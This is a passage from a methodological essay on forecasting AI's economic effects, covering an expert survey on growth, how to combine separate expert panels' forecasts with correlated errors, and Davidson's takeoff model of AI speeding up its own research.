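| Public | 40.8% / 41.0% / 18.1% | 2.0% / 2.7% / 3.5% | 2.4% |

The US economy had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five years. Even if AI surpasses the best human workers, the median economist expects it to raise growth less than one percentage point above that rate by 2030. AI experts expect somewhat more, and the gap is wider for 2045 to 2049, when their median forecast under rapid progress is 5.3% a year, compared with 3.5% for economists.

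In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, adds that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some of the people with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles.

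### Putting the parts back together

The combined forecast is the growth expected in each scenario, multiplied by the chance of that scenario and added up. Strictly, this rule needs each group's mean growth forecast, and the published figures are medians. Treating the medians as means, the economists' answers give:

**0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%**

This matches their direct forecast, but the match is weak evidence that dividing the question works. The same people supplied both sides of the comparison, so the match shows that they were consistent but doesn't measure their accuracy. Karger and colleagues also contacted experts whose direct forecast lay outside the range of their three conditional forecasts, and excluded the answers of those who did not revise them.

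For AI experts, the same calculation gives 2.85%, above their direct forecast of 2.5%. They may have failed to raise their direct forecasts enough to reflect their own views about AI. But the gap could also come from using group medians in the calculation, since these need not add up even when each person's forecasts are consistent.

Changing the probabilities has little effect on the overall growth forecast. Suppose a hypothetical capability panel gave slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, making rapid progress more than three times as likely as the economists thought. With the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario, the overall forecast rises only to about 2.8%. Their forecasts for slow and rapid progress are 1.3 percentage points apart, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only 0.13 points to forecast growth.

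The results of a second survey fit this arithmetic. In February 2026, the researchers asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a shorter version of their questions. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, yet the median direct forecast for growth to 2030 was still 2.5%. The two surveys used different samples, so the higher probability may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

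The results can also be recombined as if each group had been a panel responsible for one component:

| Source of the probabilities | Source of the growth forecasts | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Economists | 2.47% | 2.59% |
| AI experts | Economists | 2.49% | 2.61% |
| Economists | AI experts | 2.83% | 3.64% |
| AI experts | AI experts | 2.85% | 3.68% |

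The second row uses the natural division of labor, with AI experts estimating capability and economists estimating its effects. The resulting forecast is almost the same as when economists estimate both. Who forecasts the effects matters far more than who forecasts capability, changing forecast annual growth by about a percentage point by the late 2040s.

It is not obvious whether economists or AI experts should forecast the economic effects of a given level of AI capability. Economists know how earlier technologies spread, but AI experts may have a better idea of what the rapid scenario would be like. The survey's short-term questions, such as those on US growth during 2026 and the leading AI company's revenue, will provide some early evidence.

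If economists who are optimistic about AI capability also tend to be optimistic about its economic effects, an organizer who picks optimists for one panel and skeptics for the other would separate beliefs that belong together. This seems not to be a problem for 2030. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely gave a median growth forecast of 3.3% under that scenario, and those who thought it less likely gave 3.5%. There is some sign of the problem for 2050, where the corresponding forecasts are 4.0% and 3.3%.

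### Where the disagreement lies

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in growth forecasts came from capability and how much from its effects. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's range of possible growth rates. Then they considered a random draw in three steps: pick a scenario according to its average probability, pick an economist, and pick a growth rate from that economist's distribution for the scenario. Economists who thought a scenario likely had a greater chance of being picked for it. The variance of the result has four sources, shown here for growth to 2030:

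| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The first two rows add up to 94.9% before rounding, so nearly all the variance lies within scenarios. Someone who knew how capable AI would be in 2030 would still be very unsure about growth. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast is 1.49 percentage points. It falls only to 1.36 if progress is not rapid, and rises to 1.98 if it is.

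Disagreement about effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about capability. The researchers found the same pattern for every group and outcome they analyzed. It is most extreme in the AI experts' forecasts of labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050. There, disagreement about effects makes up 62% of the variance and disagreement about capability less than 1%.

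The raw answers support the same conclusion without any fitted distributions. The middle half of the economists' direct forecasts for 2030 lies between 2.0% and 3.0%. When they were all told to assume rapid progress, that range widened to between 2.9% and 4.5%. For AI experts it widened from 2.1–3.2% to 3.0–6.0%. If either group disagreed mainly about capability, sharing an assumption about it should have narrowed the range.

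The figure of 0.3% does not mean that economists agree about capability. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, this source of variance equals:

**(difference in average growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress)**

The published shares imply that average growth under rapid progress is only about one percentage point higher than otherwise. If the difference were five points and nothing else changed, disagreement about capability would contribute 25 times as much variance.

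The paper's worked example has two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 8% and 6% under rapid progress and around 2% otherwise, and who put the chance of rapid progress at 40% and 10%. Their disagreement about capability accounts for 11% of the variance and their disagreement about effects for only 3%, so the method can attribute more of the variance to either component. The result for economists depends on their belief that even very capable AI will change growth only slightly. If they are wrong, capability matters more than the decomposition suggests.

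The decomposition also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because the researchers asked for ranges only in the direct and rapid forecasts. This hides some disagreement about capability, since the middle half of economists gave slow progress probabilities from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart, so separating the two would probably add no more than one or two percentage points to capability's share, which would still be far below 16%.

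### Cunningham's opposing view

The economist Tom Cunningham drew the opposite conclusion from published forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its current effects, how quickly firms will adopt it, or how easily it can substitute for people.

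*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is the lowest, assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume instead that AI can do every task within 20 years, and get growth of about 18% a year. The highest forecast, from GATE, also projects very extensive automation. Because these forecasts describe such different technologies, someone could consistently accept the economic reasoning in all of them.

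However, some of the forecasts on the list differ for other reasons. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence for each input, and estimated a gain of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his estimate. It is hard to tell whether they disagree with him about AI or about economics, because one input, the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate, depends on what AI can do, what it costs and how willing firms are to change.

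The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham compared models with very different assumptions about AI, and those assumptions plausibly explain most of the gap between 0.07 and 30. The survey mostly reached people with moderate views, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed those with the most extreme beliefs about capability. Among its respondents, the main source of disagreement was the effects of AI.

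Still, the survey counts against the stronger claim that specialists would agree about the economy if they agreed about AI. Economists and AI experts read the same description of AI that surpasses the best human workers, and their median forecasts for the late 2040s, both far below 18%, differed by almost two percentage points.

### What separate panels would have to do differently

The scenarios combine several abilities, and people can read them differently. One participant might take "rapid" to mean excellent software but clumsy robots, another might assume that both are excellent, and a third might expect AI to go far beyond the rapid description. In each case, the decomposition would count a disagreement about capability as a disagreement about economic effects. Karger and colleagues think this made little difference, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did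 so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

Ambiguity in a scenario's wording would do more harm if separate panels forecast its probability and its economic effects. In an invented example, one forecaster reads "rapid" loosely, gives the scenario a 30% chance and expects it to add 1 percentage point to growth if it happens. Another reads it strictly, gives the scenario a 5% chance and expects it to add 6 points. Both expect an overall contribution of 0.3 points, because each person's reading affects both answers and the effects cancel. If a capability panel reads the scenario loosely and an economics panel reads it strictly, the combined forecast is 30% of 6 points, or 1.8 points. If the capability panel reads it strictly and the economics panel loosely, the combined forecast is 0.05 points.

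The survey contains a possible mismatch of this kind. Its probability question asked which scenario a group of experts in 2030 would most often choose as the best match for the world. Those experts might choose "rapid" even if robots still fell well short of the description. For the growth question, however, participants had to assume the scenario. Two panels would need a narrower definition, with software and robotics on separate scales. The economics panel should also write down what it took each level to mean.

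The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast stops at the beginning of that year, so AI could reach the rapid level too late to affect the answer. Averaging over five years also hides late changes. If growth were 2% for four years and then jumped to 8.7%, the average would be only 3.3%, the economists' median for rapid progress.

The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 have the opposite problem, because the scenarios don't describe what happens to AI after 2030. Some of the disagreement about growth in that period may come from disagreement about AI capability in the 2030s and 2040s. A capability panel should therefore forecast how capability changes over time, and the economics panel should forecast growth for years which that forecast covers.

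Participants saw a chart of past growth as they entered their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept their answers too close to history. Past growth is a sensible guide if progress is slow, but much less obviously so if AI does research better than people. If the chart pulled every forecast toward 2.4%, it also brought the forecasts for different scenarios closer together, making capability seem less important.

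Before answering the capability question, participants could read that an earlier group of experts gave average chances of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3% to slow, moderate and rapid progress. This may have narrowed their disagreement. Organizers of separate panels could show such figures to a random half of each panel and see how much the two halves' answers differ.

Some participants also gave inconsistent answers. Suppose someone's direct growth forecast has a variance of 1, and they give a 30% chance to rapid progress, under which the variance is 4. Rapid progress alone contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the variance, which is more than the total. Karger and colleagues report that between 11% and 21% of economists' forecasts were inconsistent in this way, depending on the question, although their appendix table gives about 6% to 16%. They excluded these answers from the decomposition. Some of the inconsistencies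 may come from the distributions the researchers fitted rather than from the economists' beliefs.

Separate panels would hide this problem. No one would supply both the parts and the whole, so the combined forecast would be consistent by construction even if the economics panel had misunderstood the scenarios. To catch such mistakes, the organizers could ask the economics panel for its own scenario probabilities and a direct forecast, and use them only as a check. They would also need a range of growth rates for every scenario. The researchers could infer the missing ranges from each person's direct forecast, but that inference fails when the probabilities come from someone else.

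A final difficulty is that "assuming rapid progress" is ambiguous. A recession that cut investment in AI would reduce growth and slow AI progress, so growth could be lower in the slow scenario partly for reasons unrelated to AI's effects. The combined forecast requires the growth expected if AI progress turns out to be slow, whatever the reason. An economics panel that estimated only the effect of AI itself, holding everything else constant, would be answering a different question.

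## Combining estimates from separate panels

Someone has to combine the panels' ranges into one range for the final quantity. Multiplying the best guesses is easy, but estimating the product's uncertainty is harder because it depends on whether the panels are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and no panel's own report contains that information.

### How errors combine in a product

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The logarithm of effective compute is log *C* + log *A*, where *C* is physical compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so its uncertainty follows from the rule for sums:

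**variance of the total = variance of log C + variance of log A + 2 × covariance**

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance is the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation, which runs from −1 (the errors always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they always move together). With more components, the total variance is the sum of all the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair.

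Suppose each of two panels' ten-year forecasts has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which is the error that results from getting the yearly growth factor wrong by a factor of about 1.26 every year. If the two errors are independent, the product of the forecasts has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41 orders of magnitude. This rises to √(1 + 1 + 1), or 1.73, if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to √(1 + 1 − 1), or 1.0, if the correlation is −0.5.

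The table shows what this means for a forecast, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The last column uses the earlier invented example, in which AI has to cover a million-fold gap and the best guess for growth in effective compute is tenfold a year.

| Correlation | Uncertainty of the total, in orders of magnitude | Chance that the truth is at least 100 times the best guess | 90% range for the wait |
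|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 5.2 to 7.2 years |
| 0 | 1.41 | 7.9% | 4.9 to 7.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 12.4% | 4.7 to 8.4 years |

All three rows use the same panel reports and have the same best guess of six years, but the chance of a very large surprise is more than five times higher in the last row than in the first.

The wait depends on the capability threshold divided by effective compute, so if the threshold panel and the algorithms panel both guess too high, their errors partly cancel. But someone who is too optimistic about AI will probably put the threshold too low and algorithmic progress too high, and both errors shorten the estimated wait. Whoever combines the estimates has to work out whether the errors in each pair are likely to cancel or add up.

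### What best guesses leave out

Passing a single number from one panel to the next discards all of this. RODOS, a European system for choosing emergency measures after a nuclear accident, passed only a list of averages between its modules, which covered subjects such as the spread of radioactive material and people's exposure to it. Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, attribute this to limited computing power and the lack of an agreed method. Barons and colleagues warn that such a system can favor a policy whose expected results are slightly better but far more uncertain, which could be disastrous.

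In the AI example, suppose physical compute grows 4-fold a year and the algorithms panel thinks yearly progress is equally likely to be 1.25-fold or 5-fold. The panel's natural best guess is the geometric mean, 2.5-fold, which implies that AI will reach the threshold in 6 years. The slower rate implies 8.6 years and the faster rate 4.6, for an average of 6.6. Someone who received only the best guess would see no chance of AI reaching the threshold within five years, although the panel's beliefs imply a 50% chance.

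Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, show that when the user wants an expected value, panels often need to supply only a few averages, and the conditions for combining these are milder than for full distributions. Expected economic growth, for example, requires only the probability of each AI scenario and the mean growth rate within it. The chance that growth exceeds 5% requires the full distribution of growth within each scenario.

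Simulation keeps the full distributions. In each run, a computer draws a value for every component and calculates the resulting date. The dates from thousands of runs form the forecast. Drawing each component separately means assuming that the components are independent.

To make the draws correlated, the modeler can use a copula, a function that describes how quantities vary together without changing the distribution of any one of them. The most common type, the Gaussian copula, takes four steps:

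1. Draw two independent numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, from a standard bell curve.
2. Replace the second with *ρ* × *z*₁ + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *z*₂, where *ρ* is the desired correlation.
3. Convert both numbers to percentiles.
4. Look up the value at that percentile in each panel's forecast.

With a correlation of 0.5, a run that draws the 95th percentile for compute will typically draw around the 79th for algorithms. As *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) explains, the modeler needs only each quantity's own distribution and a table of correlations. The hard part is estimating the correlations, or arranging the work so that they are close to zero.

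### When panels can work separately

Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018), in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, asked when separate reports give the same answer that one rational person would reach after seeing all the evidence. The panels first need what they call a structural consensus. Everyone must agree on which variables describe the problem and on what depends on what, though not on any numbers. The panels can then update their estimates separately, and the combined beliefs will still be coherent, if four conditions hold:

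| Condition | In plain words | How AI panels could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable | Each piece of evidence is either common knowledge or in the hands of the panel whose component it concerns | A chip specialist knows about an unpublished training method and does not tell the algorithms panel |
| Separately informed | The evidence a panel gathers for itself bears only on its own component | The algorithms panel judges efficiency from a model whose training compute is secret |
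| Cutting | No other panel has used evidence that would improve this panel's estimate | The compute panel infers a company's chip use from a model's test scores, which would also have helped the algorithms panel |
| Commonly separated | Given what everyone knows, learning the true value of one component would not change beliefs about another | An investment boom would speed up both chip purchases and research on algorithms |

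The last condition is panel independence, judged on the shared evidence alone. Leonelli and colleagues prove that the four conditions are sufficient. They also prove a rule for new data. If the panels start out independent, they can go on working separately only if the probability of the data splits into factors, each of which involves one panel's component and no other:

**probability of the data = (factor for panel 1's component) × (factor for panel 2's component) × …**

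Some pairs of panels plausibly meet all four conditions. Smith and colleagues give the example of a panel on food production and a panel on how nutrition affects children's schoolwork. The closest match in an AI forecast may be a panel on compute supply and a panel on how quickly firms adopt new technology. Studies of how factories switched to electricity, for example, contain little information about chip production.

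The delegable condition depends mostly on cooperation, which may be difficult if the panelists work for competing companies. The alternative is to exclude evidence that people cannot share. Leonelli and colleagues recommend agreeing on rules for admitting evidence, and compare them to the Cochrane reviews of medical treatments, which filter out ambiguous studies. In AI, such rules could exclude some of the best evidence, because companies keep many of their methods secret, and the resulting forecast might lag behind what insiders already know.

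### The contaminated food example

Two panels can each report their own data correctly and still produce a badly wrong total. In an invented example from Leonelli and colleagues, one panel estimates how often a food becomes contaminated and another estimates how often safety checks fail. The public is exposed when both happen. (The paper describes the second variable as successful detection, but the product only measures exposure if the variable records a failure.) A sample of 100 items gives these counts:

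| | Check works | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe food | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Contaminated food | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each panel sees only the totals for its own event and estimates a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 0.25 chance of exposure. But only 5 of the 100 items were both contaminated and missed by the checks, so anyone who saw the whole table would put the chance at about 0.05.

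The panels made this mistake because they agreed in advance to assume that checks fail equally often for safe and contaminated food. In the data, checks fail for 45 of the 50 safe items and only 5 of the 50 contaminated ones. Someone who saw the whole table but kept the assumption would still calculate 0.25, because under that assumption only the totals matter. So the example mainly shows the danger of agreeing on the wrong structure when neither panel has the data to discover the error.

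Asking the second panel how often checks fail when food is contaminated would have prevented the error. The panel would answer 5 in 50, or 0.1, and the product would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Smith and colleagues point out that if the panel supplies only its overall failure rate, nobody can reconstruct the joint probabilities afterward.

The same thing can happen with AI panels. In the earlier example, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year if compute quadruples and 1.6-fold if it only doubles. Suppose the two compute paths are equally likely, so the wait is either 6 years or 11.9 years. If the algorithms panel reports only that 2.5 and 1.6 are equally likely, multiplying the panels' estimates as if they were independent gives four equally likely waits of 6, 7.4, 8.6 and 11.9 years. The 6-year and 11.9-year waits each fall from a 50% chance to 25%, and the other 50% goes to two waits the panels don't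 expect. If the algorithms panel instead gives a forecast for each compute path, the simulation can draw the path first and then use the matching forecast, so it needs no separate estimate of the correlation between compute and algorithms.

### When two panels learn from the same model releases

Compute and algorithms specialists both study new AI models, and a model's performance reflects both components. If the developer keeps the training compute secret, the model's performance is evidence about effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), but it doesn't show how much each component contributed.

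In a hypothetical case, two panels each estimate one of two components that are multiplied to give a model's effective compute. Each panel is uncertain about its own component by one order of magnitude, and the errors are independent. A new model then turns out to have ten times the effective compute that the panels' best guesses implied. A single person with all the evidence would raise both estimates by the same factor, about 3.2. But if each panel treats the other's best guess as correct, both will raise their own estimate tenfold, and the combined estimate will rise 100-fold.

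More careful panels would allow for each other's uncertainty, and each would raise its estimate 3.2-fold. The combined best guess would then be right, but its range would be too wide. Each panel would still be uncertain by 0.71 orders of magnitude, and combining their estimates as if they were independent would give a total uncertainty of 1.0, even though the release has just revealed the total. The remaining errors are perfectly negatively correlated, because better algorithms must have made up for any compute the developer did not use.

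If each panel counts the release as its own evidence, the panels are not separately informed, and they count the same surprise twice. If they all accept it as common knowledge, they avoid the double counting but are no longer commonly separated. Their components are not independent, because learning that the developer used a lot of compute would lower everyone's estimate of its algorithms.

The best way to avoid linking the compute and algorithms panels' estimates is to find out how much compute the developer used. The compute panel can then use that figure, and the algorithms panel can use the model's performance given that figure. This splits the evidence into two factors, as the theory requires. It works less well if, as Whitfill suspects, companies with better algorithms choose larger or smaller training runs, because the size of a run is then also evidence about algorithms. Smith and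 colleagues note that a well-designed experiment can inform two panels without linking their estimates, which is another reason to prefer controlled comparisons of algorithms.

If the compute stays secret, members of both panels should analyze the release together and report a joint distribution for the two components. Leonelli and colleagues say preliminary results support using approximate methods when evidence does not separate cleanly, as long as statistical checks show the agreed structure is still plausible.

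An input shared by several panels needs similar treatment. In the food project, the price of oil affected farming, transport and what households could afford, and Smith and colleagues argue that all the panels should use the same forecast of it. AI investment similarly affects both compute and algorithms. One group can forecast investment, and the compute and algorithms panels can each give estimates for high and low levels of it.

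### Asking specialists about dependence

Some dependence may remain even after all this, for example if both panels have read the same overoptimistic papers. There is rarely enough data to measure it, so someone has to ask the specialists. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, found extensive guidance on asking experts about one uncertain quantity but very little on asking how several are related.

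Two quantities are independent for a person if learning one would not change what that person believes about the other. An organizer could start by asking a specialist, "If you learned that training compute in 2030 was ten times your best guess, would you change your forecast for algorithms?" The answer depends on the specialist's beliefs, so two well-informed people can reasonably disagree.

There are several ways to get a number. *Prior knowledge elicitation* lists six that researchers compared in two experiments in 2000, including asking directly for a correlation and asking for a conditional probability. One of the simpler questions is, "If compute turns out above your median, what is the chance that algorithmic progress is above its median too?" For a Gaussian copula, an answer of *p* converts directly to a correlation:

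**correlation = sin(π × (p − ½))**

The angle in the sine is in radians. An answer of one half means no correlation, and an answer of two thirds means a correlation of 0.5, the value in the last row of the first table.

Glaciologists have answered questions like this about sea level. In 2018, researchers asked 22 of them how snow accumulation, melting and the discharge of ice into the sea would affect the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes two questions for each pair of processes: how likely one is to be above its median if the other is above its own, and how likely one is to be above its 95th percentile if the other is. Experts who disliked giving probabilities could choose a description, which the researchers converted to a probability.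 The table shows part of their scale, and its last column is calculated from the formula above.

| Description | Chance of exceeding the median | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile | Correlation implied by the median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 80% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Positive | 70% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Weak positive | 60% | 30% | 0.31 |
| Independent | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| Negative | 30% | 2% | −0.59 |

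The second question matters because two quantities can be loosely related in ordinary conditions and closely related in extreme ones. *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence* (2018) explains that a single correlation usually cannot describe both. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.6 roughly matches the first "positive" answer, but gives 31% for the second instead of 50%. Other copulas can match both.

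For a world 5°C warmer by 2100, Kurowicka and colleagues combined the answers of the eight experts who had done best on test questions. Including dependence barely changed the average contribution to sea level, which was 587 mm instead of 589 mm. But it raised the standard deviation from 467 to 553 mm and the chance of a rise above 2,000 mm from 1% to 4.8%. No one can yet check whether the new figures are more accurate, but the difference matters for deciding how high to build a sea wall.

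The extremes may matter as much in AI forecasting. If compute and algorithms are independent, there is a 1 in 400 chance that both exceed their 95th percentiles. If their dependence is at the level labelled "positive" on the glaciologists' scale, the chance is 1 in 40.

Asking experts about dependence is demanding, however. The nine ice processes form 36 pairs, and the researchers kept the task manageable by asking about links between ice sheets only for discharge. Even so, they could not find a copula that fully matched the answers of one expert, who thought that melting and accumulation in Greenland were unrelated overall but that each was strongly related to discharge.

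Experts also make predictable mistakes when judging how events are related. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, warn that experts confuse the probability of one event given another with the reverse. For example, most breakthrough models might come from very large training runs, even if few very large runs produce a breakthrough. Asking for frequencies can help, such as "Out of 100 very large runs, how many would produce a breakthrough?" Experts may also see correlations that fit their existing beliefs, or overestimate a conditional probability because they can imagine how one event would cause the other. Organizers can offer counterexamples and any data they have, and ask experts for other scenarios before accepting a number.

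### When nobody can agree on the dependence

Even without knowing how two events are related, forecasters can calculate limits on the chance that both happen. If one panel gives a 60% chance of enough compute and another gives a 50% chance of good enough algorithms, the chance of both is 30% if they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, and it must be at least 10% because the two add up to 110%. These limits are called Fréchet bounds.

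*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies bounds of this kind to a model of disease in imported animals. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak were known only roughly. If these two inputs were assumed to be unrelated to the accuracy of the diagnostic test, the chance of losing more than 3 million was between 0 and 47.5%. Allowing any relationship between them raised the upper limit to 52.5%. In that model, better information about the infection rate and outbreak cost would probably have helped more than learning how the inputs were related. Forecasters can calculate the bounds to check whether the same is true of an AI forecast before they spend days asking specialists about correlations.

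### Choosing a method

Iskandar argues that independence is a substantial assumption that needs its own justification, and notes that there are still no practical rules for matching a method to the available information. This order of steps would be a reasonable start:

1. Bring members of all the panels together and ask, for each pair of components, whether learning one would change anyone's forecast of the other. Barons and colleagues suggest keeping a link in the model at first if people strongly disagree about it, and leaving it out if they broadly agree that it would be weak.
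2. Look for the cause of each link. If it is a shared input such as investment, forecast that input once and ask both panels for conditional forecasts. If one component affects the other, ask for the second conditional on the first.
3. If no important links remain, combine the panels' full distributions as independent. Then repeat the calculation with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 between the most uncertain components. If the conclusion stays the same, there is no need for anything more complicated.
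4. If the conclusion changes, ask the median question and run a correlated simulation. Add the 95th percentile question if the forecast will inform decisions about extreme outcomes. If the specialists give very different answers, publish the result for each answer, or the bounds.
5. Build a joint model if one correlation cannot describe the link. This is the case when algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training, when the main evidence measures only the product of two components, or when effects run in both directions, as when AI speeds up AI research. Barons and colleagues suggest breaking such loops with shorter time steps, so that this year's algorithms affect next year's compute. The panels can still estimate separate parts of a joint model, but they have to agree on its equations first.

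## Modelling the effect of AI on its own research

A forecast that runs in one direction, from compute and algorithms to capability and then to the economy, goes wrong once AI systems do a meaningful share of AI research. Capability is then an input to algorithmic progress as well as a result of it. The algorithms panel can't finish its forecast until it knows how capable AI will be each year, which depends on the algorithms forecast itself.

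In the earlier invented example, physical compute grows 4-fold a year, algorithms improve 2.5-fold, and AI takes 6 years to cover a million-fold gap. Suppose that AI becomes a useful researcher once effective compute has risen a thousand-fold, at year 3, and that each year of work on algorithms then achieves what two years did before. Algorithms improve 6.25-fold a year from that point, and the wait falls to 5.1 years. The algorithms panel might report that the speedup begins at year 3. But if physical compute only doubles each year, AI does not become a useful researcher until year 4.3, and the wait is 7.0 years. Someone who kept the panel's date would calculate 6.6 years.

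The panel should therefore supply a rule that gives the speed of research at each level of capability, so that a computer can apply it month by month.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Bio Anchors with a model of this kind. He asked how long takeoff would last, meaning the time between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could do the same for all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, so the model does not forecast when they will actually do so.

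Davidson began with what he called the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. The evidence on the size of this gap is weak and conflicting.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3 used about 300 times GPT-2's training compute, and two more jumps of that size might be enough | About 5 |
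| Brain size | If the link between brain size and IQ holds far outside the human range, a tenfold larger brain would be enough, and a tenfold larger model might need 100 times the training | About 2 |
| Horizon length | Easy tasks may need feedback within seconds, and the hardest only after a month | More than 5 |
| Partial automation | It is hard to automate part of a job without reorganizing it, so AI that manages this may be nearly able to do the whole job | Smaller than otherwise |

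His best guess was four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In the central scenario, with 2020 algorithms, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36.

The speed of crossing the gap is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate 6% of tasks (a footnote gives 3%). From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit, and worldwide spending on those chips doubles about every three years. Research spending also grows faster. Each doubling of all past research spending produces about five doublings of computation per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

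AI then speeds up AI research. If AI automates a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and the amount of research rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), so automating half the tasks at least doubles it. With very large numbers of AI workers, the extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for slow work on the others. Davidson's best guess for the maximum increase is a factor of 1/(1 − *x*)³, or eightfold when AI does half the tasks. The extra research improves both chips and software. Automation elsewhere raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. The model leaves out delays in adopting AI.

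A simplified version shows how much the loop matters. Suppose the share of tasks left to automate falls steadily from 1 to 0 over one unit of time if AI doesn't help. If AI does help, and progress is 1/*s* times as fast when a share *s* is left, then automating the last share *f* takes *f*²/2 units instead of *f*. Takeoff covers the last 80% of tasks, so it takes 0.32 units instead of 0.8, which is 2.5 times faster. The full model gives almost the same ratio:

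| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI contributing to research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

Davidson's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he took from Bio Anchors. The two models use nearly the same distribution for the training requirement. Help from earlier AI systems accounts for about six years of the difference in the central scenario.

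### How the simulations link their inputs

Davidson assumed that the inputs were correlated. He gave growth in different kinds of AI investment a strong positive correlation, since a boom in one would probably come with a boom in the others. He also linked a high training requirement to a wide gap, and a low requirement to fast growth in investment, because spending would then start from a lower base. Davidson thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common. But he also kept each input within a fixed range, which would make extreme outcomes too rare.

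The simulations also had to be consistent with AI's present abilities. If a set of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the computer redrew most of the inputs. This reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Panels that don't see each other's estimates could easily miss this constraint. One panel might reasonably suggest a requirement of 10^30 FLOP, and another a gap of eight orders of magnitude. Together these imply that 10^22 FLOP is enough to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, but developers had already trained a model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it could not automate nearly that many.

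### Criticisms of Davidson's model

Some of the model's behavior comes from convenient assumptions in its code. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected, but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. The model also uses the gap between these two requirements to set the requirements for easier tasks, so the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls about 12-fold. The investment boom then starts about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. Under a different rule that leaves the requirements for easier tasks unchanged, the boom starts at its original date and takeoff in this example lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

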